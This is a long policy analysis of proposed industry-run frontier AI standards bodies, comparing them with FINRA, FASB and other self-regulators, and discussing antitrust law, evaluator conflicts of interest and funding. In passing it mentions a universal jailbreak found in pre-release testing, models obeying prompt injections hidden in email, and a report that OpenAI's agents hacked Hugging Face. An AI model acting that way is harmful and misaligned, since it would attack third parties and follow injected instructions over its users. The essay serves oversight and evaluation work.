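On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an alternative, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposes a US standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. The body would pick benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin. Labs would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before being deployed in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

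Hassabis's text is weaker on two points than the press coverage suggested. Axios reported that a majority of the board would be independent, but Hassabis wrote only that the board "includes" independent experts and open-source representatives, which a handful of people could satisfy. His text also sets a maximum of "up to 30 days" for sharing a model before launch, so a lab that handed it over two days before launch would comply. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger commitment.

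The proposal won quick support. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, under which an AI regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises US securities markets. According to Claims Journal, it was unclear who would fund that regulator or what the SEC would do.

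The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the administration circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but the effort stalled. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times, attributes this to Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, who had each spoken to President Trump against an industry-funded regulator. They asked who would sit on it and feared that it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

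The White House then told those three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more, according to 李's article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on a Chinese financial news site. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By 24 September they had provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and listed its tasks. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how labs should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify auditors.

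They had also approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, about becoming chief executive, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). 李 reports that Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that tests the labs' models, was a possible scientific adviser. Her appointment would need safeguards, because METR might later want certification from the body she advised.

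On 29 September Trump signed a separate, voluntary accord with these three companies, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. The companies promised internal controls, oversight teams, external audits and board-level oversight, and agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, People Matters reports. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord keeps the US on a self-regulatory course. On 3 December the White House and the companies added deadlines. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor could start work a month before those standards exist. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*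 that the companies have set no date for finishing the audits.

The Standards Authority could give those auditors a common text. It appears not to have opened by early December 2026, but its founders were aiming for the end of the year or early 2027.

### How FINRA works, and who can overrule it

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It makes rules for brokerage firms, licenses the people who work there, monitors trading for manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong, so a firm that FINRA expels usually has to close.

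FINRA's by-laws require more governors from outside the industry than from inside it. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors by size class, with three seats each for small and large firms and one for mid-sized firms.

Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, FINRA must file its rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them, takes comments and approves or rejects them. The SEC normally has 45 days to decide but can take up to 240. Some routine changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. The SEC can also add or delete FINRA rules on its own initiative.

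When FINRA suspects a breach, it can demand records and testimony. Its hearing panels can fine or suspend a firm or broker, or bar them from the business. Whoever loses can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC can also penalise FINRA for failing to enforce the rules.

FINRA's power to expel firms may be lawful only because the SEC supervises it. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought that when federal law limits a business to a private body's members, that body probably can't expel a company until a public agency has reviewed the decision. If Congress required an AI authority's approval before developers could sell their systems, a developer could raise the same objection to a refusal that no agency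 had reviewed.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight, agency not named | Lacks one |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry | No public detail |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry governors | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | No public detail |
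| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary, then compulsory | Undecided |
| Approval of rules | SEC, after public comment | Not specified | No government approval |
| Appeals | Internal council, SEC, federal court | Not specified | No public detail |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | At first none, later exclusion from the US market | Undecided |
| Own testing or inspection | Yes | Yes, with federal agencies in security-related areas | Undecided |

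The lack of penalties is a serious weakness. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, also found no account of how the authority would enforce its standards. Without compulsory membership, the authority's strongest sanction would probably be to withdraw a certificate, which would hurt a developer only if customers, insurers or governments had begun to require one.

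### What developers can offer

Speed is the argument for a developer-run authority that recent events support best. Trump scrapped one executive order on AI review in May, signed a slimmer one later, and then declined to create the industry-funded regulator. Three companies that already agree can move faster than that. They could also revise their tests every quarter, as Hassabis suggests, without waiting for the SEC to approve each change. But they can agree quickly partly because Meta, Nvidia and the open-weight developers, who let others download and run their models, aren't part of the group. Admitting them would reduce the time saved.

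The labs can also pay for expertise. ETV Bharat reports that people in the industry doubt that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has the skills and money to examine increasingly complex models. A lab engineer may know of a prompt injection that no outsider has seen, which is a reason to let the engineer propose a test for it and perhaps build the software that runs it. Deciding how many emails a model may leak and still pass takes a different kind of judgement, and the engineer's employer has an interest in the answer.

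Outsiders find it harder to get access to unreleased models, although they do get some. Gadinis (2026) notes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that METR had a month with unreleased models at four labs this spring. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak and published the result. Anthropic has since promised outside evaluators permanent employee-level access. Labs can therefore let outsiders test their models without also writing the tests. However, the evaluators still lack a right to access that a lab can't withdraw after a bad result.

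### The risk of lenient standards

Critics of the FINRA model can cite FINRA's own enforcement record. In the first year it could label high-risk firms "restricted", FINRA labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 candidates in public records. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. SLCG advises firms in securities lawsuits, so it may be inclined to find fault, but Bennett is a former insider. FINRA operated under the SEC's supervision throughout, and an AI authority with no supervisor would have even less reason to be strict. Kahn, who collected these examples, still thinks a FINRA for AI may be the closest thing to regulation that the current administration will accept.

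Developers can argue that they have reason to hold one another to strict standards, because an accident at one company can hurt them all. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member. The utilities accepted these inspections because another accident anywhere could have closed everyone's reactors. AI labs may have felt similar pressure since July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. But the nuclear institute works alongside a federal regulator that can shut a plant, and most utilities then had local monopolies. An AI lab that delays a model to fix a weakness may lose customers to a competitor, so it has more to gain from an easy standard than a utility did.

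Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. If the labs also controlled the body that certifies auditors, a strict auditor could lose both its client and its certification.

### The effect on public law

A private authority may also give legislators an excuse to do nothing. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wants a precise timetable for making them compulsory. More than 20 countries and the EU have called for binding government oversight to replace corporate self-regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*.

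A private scheme could displace the public oversight proposed in California. In November an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state license AI auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that companies could not choose their own. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) also describes proposals to allow emergency shutdown orders and to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. If the Standards Authority certifies its own auditors before the state licenses any, its members will probably argue that a state licence is a costly duplicate.

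Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, replies that private rules often prepare the way for public ones. According to Gadinis, the EU's AI Act largely copied procedures that companies had already built. The main example is accounting, where the profession set up an international committee in 1973 to write standards. For about 25 years the committee was run like a club. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 it became a board whose full-time members had to give up their ties to firms, and in 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

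This history supports letting a private body write AI standards more than it supports letting one control them. The accountants reformed when a regulator withheld something they wanted. The US government currently asks for little, so it has little to withhold, but California, the EU or a large public buyer could refuse to recognise the authority's certificates until the authority meets their terms. They would have to do so early, because once hundreds of contracts cite the certificates, a refusal will also hurt the buyers.

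### Rivals and open-weight developers

The authority would write the benchmarks that determine which developers must follow its rules. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers probably won't be in the first round of evaluations, but a later model that crosses the threshold could bring them in. They would then have to follow rules that their competitors wrote. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

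A standards authority run by AI developers could exclude a rival through a rule that never mentions it. Suppose the authority gave developers a week to correct any model that obeys hidden instructions in email. OpenAI could update the model on its own servers. A developer that had published its model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy, could issue a correction but couldn't make users install it. A committee made up only of companies that keep their weights private might not notice that a rule reasonable for their own products is impossible for the other developer to meet.

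Hassabis's proposal partly meets this objection by exempting models below the frontier and giving open-source representatives a place on the board. The exemption protects most start-ups and universities, but not an open-weight developer whose next model reaches the frontier, which is the case that worries the authority's rivals.

Some of the opposition has little to do with who gets a seat on the authority. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards altogether, and Nvidia sells chips to companies that want to build faster. Cohere's complaint is narrower. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Cohere signed the Paris call for AI safety and security alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. That pledge includes common technical standards. Gomez appears to object to who writes the rules, and the founders could remedy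 that by letting others write them too.

### Amodei's preference for a statutory agency

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants more public control than his company's own plan would provide. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that in June he argued for a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with statutory power to block unsafe models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the agency would have this power from its first day, whereas Hassabis would begin with voluntary review. Anthropic's part in the Standards Authority fits this view only if the authority is a stopgap.

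Gadinis objects that the president would control a new agency. He argues that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A president could then have a model blocked or released depending on whether its maker was a political opponent or a friend. The objection applies equally to a FINRA for AI, because the SEC, which would oversee it, would also answer to the president.

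Amodei can fairly reply that the White House intervened against Anthropic's models in June without any AI agency, so doing without one doesn't keep politics out. A statute could at least require published criteria and written reasons, and let developers challenge refusals in court. But Congress would have to pass one, and it has moved slowly. For the next year or so, the realistic choice in the US is between a private authority and each company's own standards, with state law as a check on either.

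### Five questions for any version of the authority

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy argued in July that the regulator's design mattered more than the choice of FINRA as a model. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, and Duffy works on technology policy at the Council on Foreign Relations. They treat five unresolved questions as design requirements, not reasons for delay.

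Nguyen and colleagues compare labs that fund their own evaluators to banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's majority of public governors helps protect its independence, but their interests can shift over time until the majority is public in name only. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore keep industry from funding whoever defines "safe" and "tested", but let it pay for shared testing equipment.

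The second question is national security. A test may reveal that a model can help attack a power grid, and a body with early access to every lab's models would be a prime target for spies. One proposal is to publish ratings, give the lab confidential findings and give the government classified details, with this arrangement agreed before the first finding arrives. Officials could pass on intelligence about threats but wouldn't write the tests. An authority that tests for such abilities can't stay wholly private, because it would need someone cleared to receive the classified details.

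Legitimacy is a problem abroad and at home. Officials in Brussels or Tokyo may not accept an American industry body as a judge of world standards, and the public may distrust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. The remedy is to reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and to set aside protected funding to test how AI affects people's rights. Reserving seats for allies still wouldn't bring in China. Hassabis wants the rules to cover every frontier model but, as TechCentral points out, doesn't explain how a US body would make Chinese developers submit theirs.

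Nguyen and colleagues' fourth question covers both model access and talent. Labs now grant access release by release, under non-disclosure agreements, and employ most of the people who could test a model well. Nguyen and colleagues would put multi-year funding and model access in the same agreement, so that a lab can't quietly withdraw either. They would extend access to models that a lab uses only internally. They also want conflict-of-interest rules and stable careers for evaluators, so that evaluators don't treat the work as a step toward a job at a lab.

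Measurement is the last question and the hardest, because better governance can't solve it. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models as scores rise, results often omit their uncertainty, and a system can change after its test. If the email assistant passes in January and its maker updates the model in March, the certificate no longer describes the current product. Nguyen and colleagues propose certifying a developer's process and its continuous monitoring, and calling early results provisional. This is sound advice, but a process certificate is easier to earn than a low failure rate, so buyers should also ask for the measured rate.

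They wrote before the September plan, when they expected a body under the SEC. Most of their remedies would work in a private authority that adopted them voluntarily, but without a supervisor, its founders could later drop the remedies.

### When a safety agreement becomes an antitrust problem

Competitors who agree on safety rules also risk breaking antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those that fix prices or limit output, but they usually judge technical standards by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

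A safety motive isn't in itself a defence to an antitrust claim. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978. It held that Congress had decided that competition serves the public, and that an industry couldn't substitute its own view.

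The Standards Authority's tasks therefore carry different risks. A shared definition of indirect prompt injection doesn't restrain anyone, and a common test lets customers compare products. An agreement to buy only from certified suppliers is riskier because it can shut out a competitor. An agreement among labs to delay their next models looks most like a limit on output, and Hassabis's proposal allows for that kind of coordination.

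Publicly supporting a slowdown is legally safer than running a joint authority. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the idea, The Straits Times reports. A customer who sued their companies would have to prove an agreement, and executives praising the same idea in public doesn't amount to one. A joint authority with minutes, votes and a common release rule would give that customer much better evidence.

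Government supervision could have reduced this risk. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a dealer without giving him reasons or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied, partly because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court found the exchange's fixed commissions immune because the SEC supervised them. A statute that put an AI authority under an agency with similar powers might have earned it similar protection, but the private plan includes no such supervision.

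The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 offers a smaller protection. If a standards body has notified the antitrust agencies and loses an antitrust case, it pays only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. Courts must also weigh the benefits of its standards before ruling them illegal. To qualify, the body needs open procedures, balanced interests, due process, appeals and consensus. A group of three companies would probably not qualify, and the protection doesn't cover the members of a body that does.

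Congress could also exempt AI safety agreements from antitrust law. That would go too far for agreements on definitions and tests, because the legal risk is modest and companies could use a blanket exemption to hide a deal on prices or release dates. Published guidance from the antitrust agencies would probably be enough. But private plaintiffs could still sue despite the guidance, so a coordinated slowdown would still need a law or a government order.

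### Terms for joining

A university or smaller developer invited to join the Standards Authority can't provide the supervisor that the authority lacks, but it can set conditions for joining. The most useful condition is that an outside body can veto board appointments, an arrangement modeled on regulators' oversight of the accounting board. California's government or a group of allied AI institutes could hold this veto without waiting for the federal government to act.

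The developers should also let people who don't work for any lab decide what score passes a test, what counts as a reportable incident and which auditors to certify. Developers can still propose attacks, build test software and comment on drafts. The charter should transfer these three powers to a public supervisor as soon as a legislature creates one, so that the authority has no position to protect by opposing the law.

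If the founders refuse these terms, the authority's documents may still be good technical guidance. A hospital buying the email assistant could use the authority's list of tests, but it should choose the pass mark and the auditor itself.

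## Paying for the work and limiting conflicts of interest

Writing a taxonomy costs little compared with building the models it describes, but maintaining it is a continuing expense. The host has to pay editors every month, and a scenario library also needs engineers, computing time and secure storage for held-out scenarios. Because funders can usually withdraw their money, an editor deciding whether a flaw in a sponsor's product deserves its own entry may think about next year's budget, even if the sponsor never asks for a favour.

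### Government contracts

A federal contract had paid for the CVE catalogue for 25 years, but few users had reason to think about it until it nearly lapsed in April 2025. MITRE gave the programme's board one day's notice of the possible lapse, although security teams worldwide relied on the catalogue's numbers and it had published about 40,000 records in the previous year. At the last minute, CISA extended the contract for 11 months.

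Users reacted as if the programme's funding had lapsed. Members of the CVE board announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the programme and draw money from several sources. A computer emergency centre in Luxembourg set up a rival numbering scheme that needs no central authority. The EU's cybersecurity agency opened a vulnerability database that it had already been preparing. In September 2025 CISA published a plan to keep the government in charge. CISA argued that privatising the catalogue would create conflicts of interest, but promised to look at more diverse funding. The programme continued after the extension ended in March 2026, but people who track software flaws now have more than one numbering scheme to watch.

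The great advantage of government money is that no company can withdraw it after an unwelcome entry. A host that accepts it should ask for at least six months' notice of any lapse and for permission to take money from others. It should also build a reserve large enough to pay its editors for a year.

### Dues and sponsorship

MITRE pays for much of its AI work with company money. Its Center for Threat-Informed Defense is a research programme that members fund, and Secure AI, the project that feeds the ATLAS catalogue, is the largest in the programme's history, with 17 members, according to the MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *2025 Impact Report*. Members propose ideas and choose which projects to join. Every company in the top membership tier has a seat on the Center's advisory council, as do the founding members, while non-profits can join the Center only by invitation. Of the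 council's 14 advisers, 13 work for companies, including four banks. The other runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit. (This council is separate from the one that advises on ATT&CK.)

Members influence what ATLAS covers by choosing what to study, although they don't vote on its entries. A bank has good reason to pay for research on AI agents that commit fraud, but none of the members has much reason to pay for a study of attacks on a benefits office's chatbot. If nobody studies those attacks, the catalogue will contain little about them, and a reader may conclude that they are rare. MITRE could reduce this bias by reserving part of the dues, perhaps a fifth, for topics that outsiders propose and its editors select.

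OWASP's AI project sells sponsorship in tiers. Under its neutrality statement, printed in the 2025 edition of the Top 10, sponsors receive recognition but no special role in governance. In March the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) welcomed eight new sponsors, several of which sell AI security products. It also reported that larger companies had bought five former sponsors, and cited these acquisitions as evidence of its frameworks' influence on the AI security market.

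The neutrality statement covers only formal power. Four of the new sponsors, Fujitsu, NeuralTrust, Capsule and Straiker, also describe themselves or their staff as contributors, and Fujitsu uses the project's mappings to develop its own scanning products. A vendor can therefore sponsor the project while its staff argue for a new category as volunteers. The conflict is most obvious in the project's other publications, which include a guide to security products and criteria for choosing a vendor to attack-test an AI system. Readers would learn more from a list of the sponsors whose staff worked on each entry than from a general promise of neutrality.

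Sponsorship by security vendors probably makes a list of attacks longer and more alarming, because every category is a potential market. Dues from AI developers would push the other way. If a host takes money from both, the two pressures would cancel out only on questions where the groups disagree. Neither group gains, for example, from an entry showing that an easy change of settings would stop an attack.

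### Donations and sales

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. Most of its funding comes from foundations and individuals. However, it uses large quantities of free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

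In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied who controlled the money, data and computing power in 12 African evaluation projects. They counted a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource because the evaluator controls it for the funded period, but counted a provider's free credits only in part because the provider can withdraw them. Evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control these resources were at most partly independent. A scenario library should therefore use grants to pay for its computing time if it can, even when a developer offers that time for free.

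Koivula and Tlaie (2025) say in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small for the number of assessments governments want. A foundation may also care about some harms more than others. For example, one that worries mostly about engineered pandemics may not pay anyone to maintain a taxonomy entry on leaked salaries.

Formal standards bodies also earn money by selling their texts. ISO/IEC 42001, ISO's management standard for AI, costs about 200 Swiss francs. With thousands of buyers, no single company can threaten the budget by refusing to pay. But a paywall is a poor fit for a taxonomy, because people need access to the definitions to use the same words for the same attacks. Sales also give a body a financial incentive to publish new editions whether or not the attacks have changed.

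Court rulings have made it riskier to rely on sales to fund any text that may become law, including a taxonomy that its host wants legislators to cite. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the public must have access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law. In September 2023 a US appeals court ruled that a non-profit could post standards online once laws had incorporated them.

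### A fee that companies can't withhold

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, began in 1973 with contributions from accounting firms and companies, plus income from publications. The contributors were often companies whose reported profits its rules could reduce. In 1993 FASB proposed that companies count staff stock options as an expense. Companies objected strongly, the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution opposing the proposal, and FASB settled for requiring only a note in the accounts.

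Enron's dealings with the international accounting board show how a donor might think about a voluntary gift. In early 2001 the energy company was considering a request to give the board's foundation $500,000 over five years. A partner at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, asked in an email whether the gift would bring access to the trustees. A Senate committee released the email after Enron collapsed.

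Congress changed FASB's funding in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Every company with publicly traded shares, apart from the smallest, now owes an annual fee that depends on its market value:

fee = amount to be raised × (company's average market value ÷ total market value of all the companies that pay)

Suppose FASB needs $30 million and a company accounts for 2 per cent of the total market value. The company owes $600,000, regardless of how FASB's latest rule affects its reported profit. The SEC reviews the budget each year. The Act also requires that most of the standard-setter's trustees have had no tie to an accounting firm in the previous two years.

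In December 2004 FASB required companies to count stock options as an expense, although the House of Representatives had voted that summer to restrict the rule. The fee may have helped FASB resist the pressure, but so did the accounting scandals, which had made it embarrassing to oppose stricter rules. The episode shows that a compulsory fee can protect a body from the companies that pay it, but not from the politicians who impose it. In May 2025 the House voted to abolish the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors and is funded by a similar fee. The board survived because the Senate dropped the provision after a procedural ruling.

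Credit-rating agencies are also funded by the companies they affect, with much worse results. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate their securities. A bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to another (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). The agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors who relied on those grades lost heavily.

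A bank could take its securities to a more lenient rating agency, but a company can't switch from FASB to a more lenient standard setter. AI evaluation now looks more like the rating business. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

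This kind of shopping can also affect taxonomy hosts, even though they don't grade anyone. A company unhappy with one host's definition of an incident can move its sponsorship to a host with a narrower one, and at least six kinds of organisation now compete for the work.

There are two main proposals for a pooled fund for AI assessments. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading developer contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, but the plan depends on the companies agreeing to it. Kalkar and colleagues instead want a law that requires payment in advance, a fund administrator that neither companies nor evaluators help govern, and a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents.

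A taxonomy would need far less money than either fund, but the law would have to settle who pays. FASB's formula wouldn't work for a developer whose shares aren't publicly traded, so AI revenue or spending on computing would be a better basis for the fee. Charging only developers would let security vendors and large users of AI benefit without contributing.

Until a legislature acts, a host can imitate parts of the levy by contract. Members could commit their dues for five years, under a published formula, with no refund if they dislike an entry. Meta similarly put $130 million for six years into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions on users' posts. Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still depends on Meta to refill the trust. A taxonomy host with 20 contributors and a cap on each one's share would be less dependent on any single funder.

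### Who pays for definitions and who pays for equipment

Nguyen and colleagues would go further than a levy by structurally and financially separating three functions: writing safety specifications, building test infrastructure, and carrying out evaluations. No money generated by an AI company could influence the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". The labs would instead pay for shared instruments that every evaluator could use, perhaps through MLCommons.

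In the email case, the specification would determine whether drafting the message and then asking for permission counts as a failure. The infrastructure would include a simulated mailbox and software that runs the same attack a thousand times. The labs know how to build these tools and can easily afford them, so their money would do the most good and the least harm there.

The boundary is harder to keep in the scoring software. If engineers paid by the labs write a program that checks only the outbox, an assistant that drafts the forbidden message and asks for permission will pass, even if the specification counts the draft as a failure. The people who write the specification should therefore control the scoring code, or at least test it on cases with known answers. Developers funding the benchmarks themselves raises the same concern.

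Taken literally, the proposal would also rule out FASB's method, because a levy on AI companies is money generated by AI companies. It would rule out many foundations too, if their wealth includes AI shares. That leaves general taxation, and relying on it exposed the CVE programme to a single contract deadline. The proposal's aim is sound, and a fee set by law seems compatible with it, unlike dues and sponsorship, because the payer can't withhold the money or choose who receives it. Nguyen and colleagues could reply that companies would lobby over the size of the levy, and FASB's history suggests that companies would do so.

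In a workable arrangement, a multi-year government grant, eventually replaced by a levy, would pay the editors who write definitions, and industry would pay for the test equipment. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a precedent for combining public and industry money. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry both fund it, but separate committees choose the research and review the results without involving the sponsors.

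### What AEF-1 asks of evaluators

A well-funded body can still appoint an editor who owns shares in the company whose product is under discussion. People who understand attacks on AI have often worked for AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees may hold equity they can't sell for some time. Former employees may also hope to return to those companies.

The most detailed attempt to deal with such conflicts in AI testing is AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations. The Forum published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum.

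AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's access to the system, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. It also covers conflicts of interest:

- The developer of the system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts, including any equity stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator.
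- A checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.
- People who hold shares directly in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does, should not take part.

Evaluators have begun to use the AEF-1 checklist, sometimes in ways that embarrass a developer. AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, disclosed that it got four days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model, although OpenAI had agreed to five. Anyone reading the results can take the short evaluation into account, even though AEF-1 couldn't get SecureBio more time.

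### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's members are independent at all. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between AI companies, evaluators and charities associated with effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar). Wealthy investors put money into AI companies and also fund the charities, which fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks whether the public would trust a group called "Cleaner Futures" to inspect BP and Shell if a charity close to the oil industry paid for it.

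This argument shows that influence is possible, but not that it changed any finding. Bak-Coleman's own standard is less demanding. He takes it from METR's conflict policy, under which staff should imagine publishing every detail of a conflict and ask whether an unaffiliated reader would then trust the assessment materially less. By that standard, a donor's large holding in an AI company matters even if the donor never contacts the evaluator.

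People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 3 December, lists gaps in the text of AEF-1. The employment question covers only people who work for a company at the time of the evaluation, so it misses someone who resigned a month earlier, recently finished a consulting job, or has a job offer. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

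One of Bak-Coleman's examples comes from a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. An evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, but the accurate answer to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own published disclosures for the job talks, so METR disclosed more than the checklist required. A less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same answer and disclosed nothing else.

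Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the assessor but doesn't bar the developer's competitors from doing so. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, would be one of its embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a lab. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

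The remaining gaps concern relatives, donors and future access. AEF-1's family rule covers only spouses, partners and dependants, so an evaluator could give shares to a sister and remain eligible. Donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A developer may also decline to invite back an evaluator who criticises it, and METR's remark about staying cordial supports Bak-Coleman on this point. Only a legal right of access would remove this pressure on evaluators, because disclosure cannot stop a developer from refusing access.

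The Forum had already gone beyond AEF-1 on one of these points. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, would bar frontier AI companies, including competitors, from owning or governing an embedded evaluator. It would also bar other significant business between the evaluator and the company it evaluates, and any payment that depends on the findings. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business, because Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to companies. The concern is not new, since Arthur Andersen earned millions from consulting for Enron while auditing its accounts. The letter is not binding, so the Forum could close the gap more firmly by adding the ban to AEF-1.

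The best argument for lenient rules is that strict rules might leave nobody to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. That is a good reason to let them take part, but it doesn't justify hiding a job offer. Bak-Coleman's December criticisms are more useful than the other set because the Forum could address most of them by asking a few extra questions.

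### Which rules suit the people who write taxonomies

AEF-1 governs evaluators, who judge one company's system at a time, and its equity rule applies to shares in "the evaluated company." A taxonomy editor's definition may affect dozens of companies, so the same rule would miss almost all of an editor's financial conflicts. It would work for editors only if it covered shares in every company whose products the definition affects.

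The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology offer a closer model, since their treatment guidelines, like taxonomies, affect many products at once. As Bak-Coleman describes their policy, a panel member's tie to a company counts if the company makes a drug or device that competes with one in the document. A member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. The same rule would let a taxonomy committee use a member's knowledge without giving that member a vote on the parts affected by the tie.

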